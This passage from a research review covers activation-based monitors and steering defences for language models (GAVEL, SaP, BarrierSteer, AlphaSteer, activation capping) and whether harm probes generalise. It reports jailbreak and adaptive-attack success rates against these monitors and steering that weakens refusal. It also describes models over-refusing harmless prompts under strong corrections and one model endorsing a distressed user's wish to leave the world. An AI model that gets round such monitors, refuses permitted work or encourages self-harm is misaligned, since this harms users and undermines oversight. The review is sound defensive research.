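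The researchers tested only whether GAVEL detects misuse, although its rules can also steer the model or replace its answer. A false alarm does much less harm if it alerts a human reviewer than if it ends the conversation.

Several rules are also broader than the harm they are named after. The elections rule is

c8 ∧ c19

which means creating content and discussing electoral politics. It covers propaganda, but also a neutral guide to registering to vote. A company may have good reasons to keep its chatbot away from elections altogether, in which case flagging the guide is correct. The rule then expresses the company's policy, not a judgement that the guide is harmful.

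The tax-scam rule requires both a threat and the topic of taxation, and its definition of a threat includes warnings of tax consequences. An accurate reminder that late filing leads to a fine might therefore trigger it. The shopping-scam rule requires personal information, payment tools and any instruction to the user, and much honest customer service involves all three.

### Putting the policy in the formula

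Boolean rules avoid part of the rule blindness that Sadhu and colleagues found in compliance detectors, because the formula encodes the policy and the detector doesn't have to process it. If a political party removes the elections rule from its own chatbot, only conversations that no other rule flagged are affected.

Changing a formula is quick if its elements already exist. Adding a new element requires new texts, new activations and further training of the detector. The elements could also have a form of rule blindness, for example if a detector for threats responded to any hostile tone.

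The alternative is to train a probe on the policy as a whole. *AASE* (2026), a preprint from Google, includes probes for company policies, harmful content and prompt injection (instructions to an AI agent hidden in outside text). Training on contrasting pairs of examples should keep topic and style from influencing the probe. The policy probes reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on three policies. A probe adds only 0.002 milliseconds to the model's running time.

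High scores like these should be compared with the scores of simple methods. Sadhu and colleagues judged that four of seven public compliance benchmarks could not test whether a detector uses the policy, because a classifier that only counted words in the case did about as well as their probe or better. On the benchmark where their probe scored 0.952, a direction that separates positive from negative film reviews scored 0.914 on average. A near-perfect AUROC on a company policy could therefore mean that the violations in the test set sound worse than the compliant cases. Swapping in a policy that permits what the old one prohibited would show whether the detector is responding to the policy or to how the cases sound.

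AASE's harmful-content probe also caught 88% of harmful cases, compared with 50% for Llama Guard 3. But the probe's threshold was chosen to catch more harm even if that meant more false positives, so the result doesn't show that the probe is better overall.

### Consent, purpose and degree

Some norms are hard to express as a formula over a few on/off elements, and *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) offers evidence on which ones. The paper used software to learn short Boolean formulas for 24 classification tasks, treating each sparse-autoencoder feature from Gemma 2 9B as either active or inactive. The formulas used 3.8 features on average and were 80.5% accurate, compared with 81.7% for a probe that could use all 16,384 features of one layer.

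The average combines opposite results on two types of task. On 13 tasks where the answer depends on which concepts appear in the text, such as detecting spam, the formulas beat the probe by 2.6 percentage points. On 11 tasks where it depends on how parts of the text relate to each other, the formulas trailed by 5.6 points, and by 8.5 on a task about moral duties. The formulas also had an advantage because they could use every layer and token, while the probe used only the last token at one layer. With equal access, the formulas trailed by 7.6 points over all tasks.

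Boolean logic itself doesn't seem to be the cause. When Spanioli and David gave the same selected features to four more flexible types of classifier, average accuracy stayed between 80.4% and 80.6%. The selection of features is a more likely cause. It ranks each feature by

|P(active | positive) − P(active | negative)|

which is how much more often the feature is active in one class than in the other. This misses features that matter only in combination. In the crossed test with two data-retention rules, for example, neither the rule nor the scenario predicts the answer alone, so a feature for either would score zero. Yet a formula that combined the two features could classify every case correctly.

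Consent is harder because it links particular people to particular facts. Suppose GAVEL had an element for consent, and Alex agrees that the doctor may tell a specialist about the diagnosis. The entry for consent becomes 1, and it is still 1 if a journalist then asks about Alex. The rule "personal information AND NOT consent" would not trigger, although Alex never agreed to tell the press. The rule would also raise a false alarm if the model mentioned the diagnosis one sentence before the consent.

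A richer logic could store a statement such as consent(Alex, diagnosis, specialist) and compare its parts with the current recipient. The detector would have to extract and match the names, not just detect that consent was mentioned. The privacy experiments found separate subspaces for the recipient and the type of information, so some of the information needed may be readable from activations.

Purpose can depend on facts outside the conversation. A fake phishing email for staff training may be identical to a real one except that the employer approved it. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, studied such cases with five leading models that worked with business data. Whether an action was allowed depended on facts unavailable to the models, such as a property of a customer's record or something from earlier in the session. An enforcement system with access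 to those facts did substantially better than a filter that read only the content. A rule over activations would have the same limitation as the filter, because the model can't compute activations from records it has never received.

A presence vector can't represent degree because it holds only ones and zeros. One flattering sentence and an hour of flattery both set the element for sycophancy to 1. The geometric-mean score doesn't fix this, because it measures the detector's confidence. A probability of 0.6 for a threat means the text may contain a threat, not that the threat is mild.

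*PL-Guard* (2026) uses a more careful way to combine uncertain judgements about text, in a programming language for probabilistic logic called ProbLog. If creating content has a probability of 0.9, an instruction to click 0.8 and personal information 0.3, and the three are independent, the phishing rule without c6 has a probability of

0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.77

On XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for over-refusal, this approach led to less unsafe compliance but more over-refusal than a language model acting as judge. The probabilities still measure confidence, so severity would need its own element.

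### From formulas to programs

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, argue that real policies require counting, comparing numbers and keeping track of order, all of which ordinary code can do. They also argue that Boolean rules can't determine which question to ask next or repeat a check on each part of a document. Their system turns a written policy into a Python program. The program sends narrow questions to small language models, extracts exact values such as dates without a model, and computes the verdict from the results. A rule such as "hand over to a human after the third complaint" becomes a counter.

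During development, a stronger model looks for cases where the program and the written policy would conflict, and SCOPE revises the program to handle them. On four tasks based on real policies, SCOPE had the best average accuracy of the methods Mazza and Levi compared. It matched leading reasoning models while running on cheaper ones, and its verdicts changed less across repeated tests.

SCOPE reads text, but a program could also take element scores from activations as input. GAVEL's rules could then depend on how often elements occur and in what order, with far less computation than asking a language model each question. The search for counterexamples would also help, since it might well find the newsletter and the late-filing reminder before real users did.

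Rozenfeld and colleagues defend Boolean rules against the complaint that they are too rigid. They argue that settings where safety matters most need exact definitions that outsiders can audit, and that formulas provide them. An error in their own phishing rule supports this. The plain-language version lists an instruction to grant something (c5), while the formula uses an instruction to provide something (c6). A reader can find that mistake quickly, but a similar one in a probe with thousands of weights would be nearly impossible to see.

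However, auditing the formula doesn't show whether each element is detected correctly. An auditor can read the definition of a threat and the 300 texts that illustrate it, which makes this element easier to interpret than a facet of a polytope. But the auditor still has to test the detector to find out whether it treats a reminder about late filing as a threat.

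## How can activations be corrected when a constraint is violated?

A rule that stops the model ends the conversation, even if it detected a violation by mistake. Correcting the activation instead lets the model continue. Ideally, the correction turns a harmful answer into a safe one and hardly affects a harmless one. Adding a fixed steering vector can't do this, because it changes every activation by the same amount.

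In the toy model with safe and unsafe requests, subtracting half of the direction (4, 2) brought the flagged request under the limit of 22. But this subtraction lowers every request's score by 10. Unsafe request E falls from 34 to 24, which is still over the limit, and safe request A falls from 8 to −2 even though it was already under the limit. Subtracting more of the direction would bring E under the limit but lower A's score even further.

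In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added a fixed refusal direction to Llama 3.1 8B's activations on every prompt. The share of jailbreak prompts the model resisted rose from 48% to 100%, but the share of harmless XSTest questions it answered fell from 92.4% to 4%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 81% to 65%. On Gemma 2 9B, a fixed refusal direction reduced arithmetic accuracy from 79% to zero.

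### Moving to the nearest safe activation

SaP, whose safe region has many flat sides learned from safe and unsafe examples, corrects an activation only if it lies outside that region. It then looks for the nearest activation inside. With one flat constraint w·h ≤ ξ and ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest safe point to an unsafe activation h is

h* = h − ((w·h − ξ) / ‖w‖²) w

This is called projection. In the toy model, ‖w‖² is 4² + 2² = 20. The flagged request at (6, 3) is 8 over the limit, so we subtract 8/20 = 0.4 times (4, 2). This moves it to (4.4, 2.2), where it scores exactly 22, the limit. Request E is 12 over, so we subtract 0.6 times (4, 2). The safe requests A, B and C don't move.

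SaP measures distance by adding the absolute changes to each number. By this measure, the nearest safe point to (6, 3) is (4, 3), because the first number has the larger weight and changing it alone takes a total change of 2 instead of 2.4.

SaP's facets also apply to the features its encoder computes, not directly to the activation, so no simple formula gives the answer. SaP searches for it with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the activation to reduce a penalty for distance and violations. At each token, it does the following:

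1. Run the model up to the chosen layer.
2. Leave the activation alone if it satisfies every facet.
3. Otherwise, replace it with the nearest safe activation the search can find.
4. Run the remaining layers and choose the next token.

The search takes a limited number of steps, so the replacement may still be slightly outside the safe region.

Chen and colleagues tested SaP with nine attack methods from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. They trained it on prompts from the three most successful methods for each model. The average attack success rate fell from 12.92% to 0.26% on Llama 2 7B, from 55.77% to 3.25% on Ministral 8B, and from 27.57% to 11.81% on Qwen2 1.5B. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, hardly changed.

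Using the same polytope to refuse requests instead of correcting activations lowered Ministral's MMLU accuracy from 63.4% to 28.5%, so the polytope must have flagged many ordinary exam questions. Correcting the activations left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that false alarms do less damage when the response is a small correction.

Chen and colleagues observed that SaP often made Ministral's replies incoherent under attack. An incoherent reply counts as a successful defence, so some of the improvement on Ministral may not be real safety. The three-axis privacy steering had a similar problem. MMLU can miss this damage because it tests ordinary questions with short answers, not long replies to attacks.

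Chen and colleagues found that an ordinary neural network classified the test examples more accurately than the polytope (97.3% against 91.2% on Llama 2) but defended less well when used for the same kind of correction. This is probably because a classifier only has to be accurate on activations like those in its training data. A correction can produce an activation unlike any of those, which the classifier may score as safe even though it still leads to harmful text.

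### Control barriers

BarrierSteer, Tran and colleagues' method with curved boundaries, replaces SaP's search with a formula. It uses four neural networks, each of which computes a barrier b(h). The safe region is the set of activations h for which all four barriers are zero or positive.

To train the barriers, Tran and colleagues gave every token of a reply the same label as the whole reply. The harmless opening words of an unsafe reply therefore count as unsafe, which may help the barriers react before the harmful part. They obtained about 2.75 million labelled activations for each model from 320 harmful behaviours and nine attack methods.

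The correction comes from control engineering, where control barrier functions keep machines such as robots within safe limits. BarrierSteer treats the change from one token's activation to the next as a movement with velocity u, which has to satisfy

∇b(h) · u + αb(h) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇b(h) is the direction in which b rises fastest, so the first term is the rate at which the movement changes b. Well inside the safe region, b is large and the activation may move towards the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets close. Outside the region, b is negative, so the movement has to raise b, and a larger α requires a faster return.

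The model's own movement is u₀ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, where hₜ is the activation it proposes for the current token and hₜ₋₁ is the one for the previous token. If hₜ is unsafe, BarrierSteer chooses the velocity closest to u₀ that satisfies the condition. With one barrier, this is

u = u₀ + ([−(∇b · u₀ + αb)]₊ / ‖∇b‖²) ∇b

with b and ∇b computed at hₜ. The corrected activation is hₜ₋₁ + u.

Suppose the rule is that an activation's first number must not exceed 0.5, so b(h) = 0.5 − h₁ and the gradient is (−1, 0). The previous activation is (0.4, 0) and the proposed activation is (0.9, 0.2), so the proposed change is u₀ = (0.5, 0.2), and b = −0.4 at the proposed activation. The condition becomes −u₁ − 0.4α ≥ 0, so u₁ can be at most −0.4α.

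| Correction | Change in first number since previous token | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | (0.9, 0.2) |
| Projection | +0.1 | (0.5, 0.2) |
| Barrier, α = 0.1 | −0.04 | (0.36, 0.2) |
| Barrier, α = 1 | −0.4 | (0, 0.2) |

The second number is irrelevant to the rule, so neither method changes it. Projection moves the first number only as far as the boundary. The barrier update cancels the whole movement towards the unsafe side, then pushes further towards the safe side from the previous activation. Even a tiny α therefore doesn't make the correction small, because the update still returns the first number almost to its value at the previous token.

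### Merging several barriers

With many barriers, finding the best velocity exactly becomes slow. BarrierSteer's default version merges them into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ_k e^(−κb_k(h))

The number κ controls how closely B follows the lowest barrier. For barrier values of 0.2 and −0.1, κ = 100 gives B ≈ −0.1, while κ = 1 gives B ≈ −0.65. B is always below the lowest barrier, so if B is at least zero, the activation satisfies every constraint. But with a small κ, B can be negative even when all the constraints hold.

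Tran and colleagues tested merging on 14 barriers, each trained separately on one kind of harm, such as fraud or the disclosure of private information. Without steering, Qwen2 1.5B gave harmful replies to 22.77% of the test prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.74% on average, and merging all 14 reduced it to 0.86%. If merging works, a company could add a barrier for a new harm without retraining the others.

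The 0.86% result used κ = 0.01, which suggests a less favourable explanation. At that setting, B is about ln(14)/0.01 ≈ 264 below the individual barriers, unless their values differ by a hundred or more. B is then strongly negative even for an activation that only just breaks one constraint, so the correction is far larger than necessary.

With κ = 50, where B follows the lowest barrier much more closely, the harmful rate was 7.59%, worse than the average for a single barrier. Tran and colleagues think that a small κ helps because B then reflects more of the categories, but the strength of the push could also explain the improvement. They used α = 1 for this test and don't report over-refusal or general ability. In a separate experiment on Gemma 2 9B with four barriers, lowering κ from 100 to 1 reduced MMLU accuracy from 71.0% to 44.3%.

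### BarrierSteer against other steering methods

Tran and colleagues also compared BarrierSteer with other methods on 80 harmful behaviours that were not in the training data. Activation addition adds the vector from the mean unsafe activation to the mean safe activation, and directional ablation removes the part of an activation along that vector. ReFT-r1 learns a direction through training instead of subtracting means. The table gives average attack success rates over nine attack methods.

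| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Ministral 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 19.5% | 51.2% | 6.1% | 23.9% |
| Activation addition | 19.0% | 51.3% | 6.5% | 19.1% |
| Directional ablation | 13.6% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 17.0% |
| ReFT-r1 | 12.3% | 37.6% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| SaP | 8.0% | 23.9% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| BarrierSteer | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

These SaP figures aren't comparable with those from Chen and colleagues, whose split of the attack prompts allowed the same harmful behaviour to appear in both training and testing. On the stricter split, SaP gave Llama 2 no protection.

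Activation addition had almost no effect in Tran and colleagues' experiments, while Sheng and colleagues' fixed refusal vector stopped every attack on Llama 3.1. Tran and colleagues used activation addition at only one strength and one layer, so a better-tuned fixed vector might have stopped more attacks, though it would probably also have caused more over-refusal.

BarrierSteer's advantage comes from how it corrects activations as well as when it corrects them. On Gemma, Tran and colleagues applied the fixed methods only when a barrier detected a violation. Attack success was 18.2% for activation addition and 12.5% for directional ablation, compared with zero for BarrierSteer.

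Adaptive attacks, which search for prompts that get past the defended model, were harder to stop. With BarrierSteer, their success rate fell from 72% to 1.6% on Llama 2, from 74% to 19.6% on Ministral and from 62% to 24.8% on Qwen. On Gemma it fell only from 70% to 53%, with large differences between runs.

The paper gives α = 0.01 as the setting for this comparison, but only the Qwen results match that value in its table of strengths. Those for the other three models match α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, adaptive attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time on Ministral and 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more often than with no defence.

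### The price of a stronger correction

Raising α makes attacks less successful but does more damage to the model. The results for Qwen2 1.5B show the trade-off.

| α | Nine attack methods | Adaptive attack | Over-refusal on XSTest | MMLU | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.9% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
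| 0.1 | 0.1% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

On one model, BarrierSteer halved arithmetic accuracy even at the lowest strength. SaP, activation addition and directional ablation also scored between 12.4% and 13.1%. It is odd for four such different corrections to lower accuracy by about the same amount, so the cause may be how the researchers ran the steered models. On the other three models, BarrierSteer lowered arithmetic accuracy by less than two percentage points at the strengths used in the comparison.

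The usable range of the strength α can be narrow. At α = 0.1, Ministral refused 21% of harmless XSTest prompts and solved 62.6% of arithmetic problems. At α = 0.2, it refused 68.3% and solved only 10.3%, although the results varied widely between runs. An operator would have to tune α separately for each model.

BarrierSteer corrected activations 79 times faster than SaP on Qwen, taking 2.4 milliseconds per token compared with 190.67 for SaP with 100 search steps. These times cover only the correction step, for tokens that needed it. Generating all the replies to one set of HarmBench prompts took 39 seconds with BarrierSteer, 102 with SaP and 35 without steering, so BarrierSteer was about 2.6 times faster than SaP overall.

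### What the theorem guarantees

Tran and colleagues prove that an activation inside the merged safe region stays inside, assuming that the barriers are smooth and that the change between tokens behaves like a small, smooth movement. Under the same assumptions, if the activation is outside the region, the violation falls at each step to at most e^(−α) times its previous value. With α = 0.01, the guaranteed reduction is only about 1% per step.

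The theorem's bound doesn't hold for every step of the algorithm. In the worked case, suppose the previous activation was (1.5, 0) instead of (0.4, 0) and the proposed one is still (0.9, 0.2). The first number is already falling by 0.6, and α = 1 requires a fall of only 0.4, so BarrierSteer changes nothing. The activation stays 0.4 over the limit, although the theorem allows an excess of at most about 0.15. This happens because the proof starts the corrected movement from the proposed activation, while the algorithm starts it from the previous one. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a single correction may not bring an activation inside the safe region.

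A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers activations, not text. BarrierSteer has to learn its barriers from examples, whereas engineers in robotics often know where the obstacle is. Its safe region is therefore only an estimate of which activations lead to safe text. The layers after the correction can also produce harmful text. On Gemma, BarrierSteer stopped all nine standard attack methods, but the adaptive attack succeeded about half the time.

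### Leaving harmless activations alone

AlphaSteer tries to protect harmless prompts by design. Instead of testing a condition, it computes the steering vector from the activation itself:

h' = h + λΔh

Here λ sets the strength and Δ is a learned matrix. Sheng and colleagues choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction r for malicious ones. They do this by making Δ act only on the part of h in the null space of the harmless activations, the set of directions perpendicular to all of them.

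Suppose three harmless prompts have activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). They all lie on the diagonal, so the null space is the direction (1, −1). An activation's position along it is the first number minus the second, which is zero for all three prompts. A malicious training prompt at (5, 1) has the value 4, so dividing the value by 4 and multiplying by r gives this prompt the full push r. A new prompt at (3, 1) has the value 2 and gets half of r.

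In a real model, harmless activations vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so they have almost no true null space. AlphaSteer therefore treats the directions in which they vary least as the null space. Its change to the activations on harmless prompts is then small, but not exactly zero.

Sheng and colleagues report these results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Correction | Attacks resisted | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Arithmetic |
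|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Fixed refusal vector | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |

In tests by Sheng and colleagues, CAST, the conditional steering method from Lee and colleagues, failed every arithmetic problem. Sheng and colleagues think its condition misclassified the problems as malicious prompts. The failure may depend on how they tuned CAST, because it did much better in an independent test in *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026).

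For each model, Canesse and colleagues started with 50 prompts that had already obtained a harmful answer from it. They generated 19 harmful variants and ten harmless neighbours of each prompt. Five neighbours kept the structure of the harmful request but changed its purpose, and five used its alarming words in harmless ways. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B include AdaSteer, which adjusts steering strength according to how harmful the prompt seems.

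| Correction | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours not refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| Fixed refusal vector | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

CAST hardly changed MMLU accuracy, but the model refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. A general benchmark can fail to detect this over-refusal because few of its questions resemble harmful requests.

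AlphaSteer's mistakes on Llama were mostly refusals of harmless prompts with the same structure as a harmful one. It computes its null space from a set of harmless examples, so it may not protect unusual kinds of prompt. On Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, it preserved about 95% of the harmless neighbours but reduced MMLU accuracy by about ten percentage points. That drop is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect preservation Sheng and colleagues found on other tasks.

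*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports a better balance than AlphaSteer on three models. The method multiplies an existing steering vector by a separate number for each token, so an engineer can see which tokens caused the steering.

### Activation capping

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, constrain how far a model drifts from its usual role as an assistant. They asked models to play 275 characters and subtracted the average role-playing activation from the average activation of the model as itself. Their correction, activation capping, keeps the score along this direction v from falling below a limit τ:

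h' = h + [τ − h·v]₊ v

If v has length 1, this is projection onto one flat constraint, with a minimum score instead of a maximum.

The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of scores across replies in which the model played itself or a character. This was about the average score when the model played itself. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, so they capped eight of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

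Capping activations reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on persona jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a harmful character. It didn't lower performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose which layers to cap and the limit by comparing many settings on these same tests, so results on new prompts could be somewhat worse.

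They also replayed a conversation in which a distressed user had become attached to Llama and wanted to leave the world behind. The original model's reply endorsed the idea, while the capped model's reply acknowledged the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

Distance from the assistant role is only a rough guide to harm. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from Qwen's assistant role, but Qwen gave harmful answers more often when playing the demon. Capping restricts both roles in the same way.

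A limit set in English may also fail in other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the assistant direction in 31 languages for Qwen 3 32B. Cosine similarity with the English direction ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the model's normal state scored below the English limit, so capping would alter its ordinary behaviour. The change would tend to be largest in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues suggest setting a separate limit for each language.

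### Side effects on other behaviour

Steering one behaviour often changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 67 behaviours in three models. The researchers steered towards one behaviour at a time with a fixed vector, and a separate model graded the replies on all 67. Steering towards one behaviour had a significant effect on 33% to 50% of the others on average, or about 22 to 33 behaviours. Much of this came from one general shift in how long and detailed the replies were.

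Steering towards each of two behaviours can also have opposite effects on the other. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between the two vectors can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever vector is used for steering.

Engineers commonly check the safety of a new steering vector by measuring the angle between it and the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found that steering could change refusals even when the cosine similarity was small, which undermines this check.

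Steering a model for a harmless purpose can still weaken its safety. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering a model towards JSON, a format for structured data, raised the success rate of one automated jailbreak method from 20% to 26%. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) traces such changes to interference with refusal. Removing the part of the steering vector that lay along the refusal direction only partly restored the model's original safety. The vectors also made models refuse harmless prompts more often.

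Some side effects of steering are predictable in advance. Ong and colleagues used ordinary, unsteered text to estimate how steering one layer would affect later layers. For the larger side effects it flagged, their method correctly predicted 68 to 78% of the time whether the behaviour would increase or decrease.

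## Do activation detectors recognise harm or only familiar wording?

A rule that stops, steers or corrects a model is only as reliable as the score that triggers it. A probe can classify nearly every example from its own datasets correctly without detecting harm, because the harmful and harmless examples often differ in other ways, such as phrasing, length or punctuation.

In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. F1 falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The paper concludes that the model's activations hold safety information in linearly separable form. But its probes have 12.6 million weights, while a linear probe on one of this model's activations needs only 4,097 numbers. Benchmark scores alone also don't show whether the probes rely on safety information or on telltale wording.

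### Near-perfect probes on unfamiliar data

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion weights. Each probe was a standard classifier trained on the last layer's activation at the last token. The prompts came from seven harmful datasets and four harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets.

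They then trained probes on Alpaca's everyday instructions and one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three datasets not used in training. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, and Dolly contains only harmless ones. The table gives accuracy for some combinations.

| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly |
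|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% | 87.6% |

An accuracy of 0.0% on HarmBench means the probe flagged none of the harmful prompts. These figures depend on a single threshold, and the paper gives no AUROC, so the harmful prompts may have scored higher than the harmless ones on average. Some of the probes might have worked with a better threshold.

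The choice of layer made little difference. Even at the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to combine the words, probes on three of the models were 94 to 98% accurate on familiar data but 23 to 33% accurate on AdvBench. This again suggests that the probes rely on simple cues, such as the last word or punctuation mark.

### How a dataset misleads a probe

A dataset is confounded when an irrelevant feature correlates with the label. Suppose the first number of an activation is 3 for a question and 0 for a command, and the second is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose also that the training data contains only harmful questions and harmless commands.

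| Request | Activation | Score with v = (3, 1) | Score with v = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How can I forge a signature?" | (3, 1) | 10 | 1 |
| "Write a poem about spring." | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| "Write a forged reference." | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| "How can I bake bread?" | (3, 0) | 9 | 0 |

The difference in means is (3, 1), and the midpoint threshold is 5. This probe classifies the training data perfectly but misses the forged reference and flags the bread. If we train on all four rows, the harmful requests average (1.5, 1) and the harmless ones (1.5, 0), so the direction becomes (0, 1), and a threshold of 0.5 classifies everything correctly. The activations already represented harm, but the first training set produced the wrong direction.

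The transfer test in *False Sense of Security* may have a similar problem. Its two harmful training sets consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of commands. This difference can't fully explain the results, because Dolly also contains many questions and the probes classified most of them as harmless.

A classifier can separate AdvBench's harmful prompts from Alpaca's harmless instructions almost perfectly by checking only for a full stop at the end. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points out that AdvBench prompts all end with one and Alpaca instructions typically don't.

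Combining many datasets doesn't necessarily stop a detector from relying on clues to where a prompt came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text, six of them entirely malicious and five entirely benign. In those eleven, the source dataset determines a prompt's label. A classifier using sparse-autoencoder features could identify a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

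### Changing the harm and keeping the wording

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether their probes had learned wording. They first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts how often words and short word sequences occur in each class. Its accuracy on familiar data was 84 to 100%, and usually above 95%. A classifier can therefore score highly on these datasets without understanding harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes used the same cues.

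GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes, trained on the original prompts, correctly classified only 8 to 37% of these versions as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, the share rose to between 83 and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the question about killing a Python process.

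Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harm. The rewriting tests support this, though imperfectly. GPT-4o was told to substitute harmless words that sound like the harmful ones, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some of the rewritten prompts may be nonsense. The rephrased versions may also have passed because they resemble Alpaca, which another OpenAI model wrote.

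Three of the models also classified prompts with 96.5 to 100% accuracy when asked directly. The researchers infer that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that understanding. However, the paper reports these answers only for four of the original datasets, not for the rewritten prompts or XSTest, where the probes had failed.

### New sources, matched pairs and other languages

Leaving one whole dataset out of training at a time shows how much a probe depends on familiar sources. With Llama 3.1 8B, Fomin found an AUROC of 0.996 when the probe had been trained on other examples from the test datasets and 0.912 when it hadn't. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points. This is much smaller than the drop in *False Sense of Security*, probably because the probes trained on many more sources and because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

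New datasets can have the same confounds as the old ones, so matched pairs are a stricter control. For *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) assembled 450 pairs in which a harmful and a harmless request have the same topic and a similar form. For example, a request to analyse malware during an authorised investigation uses much the same vocabulary as a request to deploy it. Schwarz trained detectors on AdvBench and Alpaca, then applied them unchanged to the main set of 70 pairs.

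| Detector | AUROC on broad data | AUROC on matched pairs | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless partners flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Word counts | 0.976 | 0.535 | 73% | 66% |
| Character sequences | 0.987 | 0.567 | 79% | 80% |

The probe scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83 to 93% of pairs, while the two text classifiers barely beat chance, so the activations clearly carried something beyond vocabulary. But a single threshold can't separate harmful from harmless requests well, because the scores seem to depend so much on the topic that a harmless request about one subject can score higher than a harmful request about another.

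The same five probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, so results on XSTest don't predict how a probe will handle legitimate work on a dangerous topic. That rate is far below the 40 to 80% in *False Sense of Security*. The difference suggests that sensitivity to trigger words depends heavily on how researchers train and read the probe.

Format can also confound probes for other concepts. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a probe meant to distinguish tests of a model from real use. It flagged real use written in benchmark format as a test and missed tests written casually. A probe trained on matched pairs responded to context instead of format.

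Translation changes a prompt's words but keeps its meaning, so it can test whether a probe recognises harm or only familiar wording. A probe can still pass this test if the harmful and harmless prompts are too easy to tell apart. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. With harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, the AUROC on Qwen2.5 7B was at least 0.977 in every language. They then trained and tested on XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble its unsafe ones. The AUROC was 0.997 in English and 0.993 in French, but 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic.

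Poor translation doesn't seem to explain the large drop in Telugu, because the Arabic and Vietnamese translations were of similar measured quality and neither language had a large drop. GAVEL's success in Spanish and Mandarin is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work in languages with less training text.

### The case that probes do find harm

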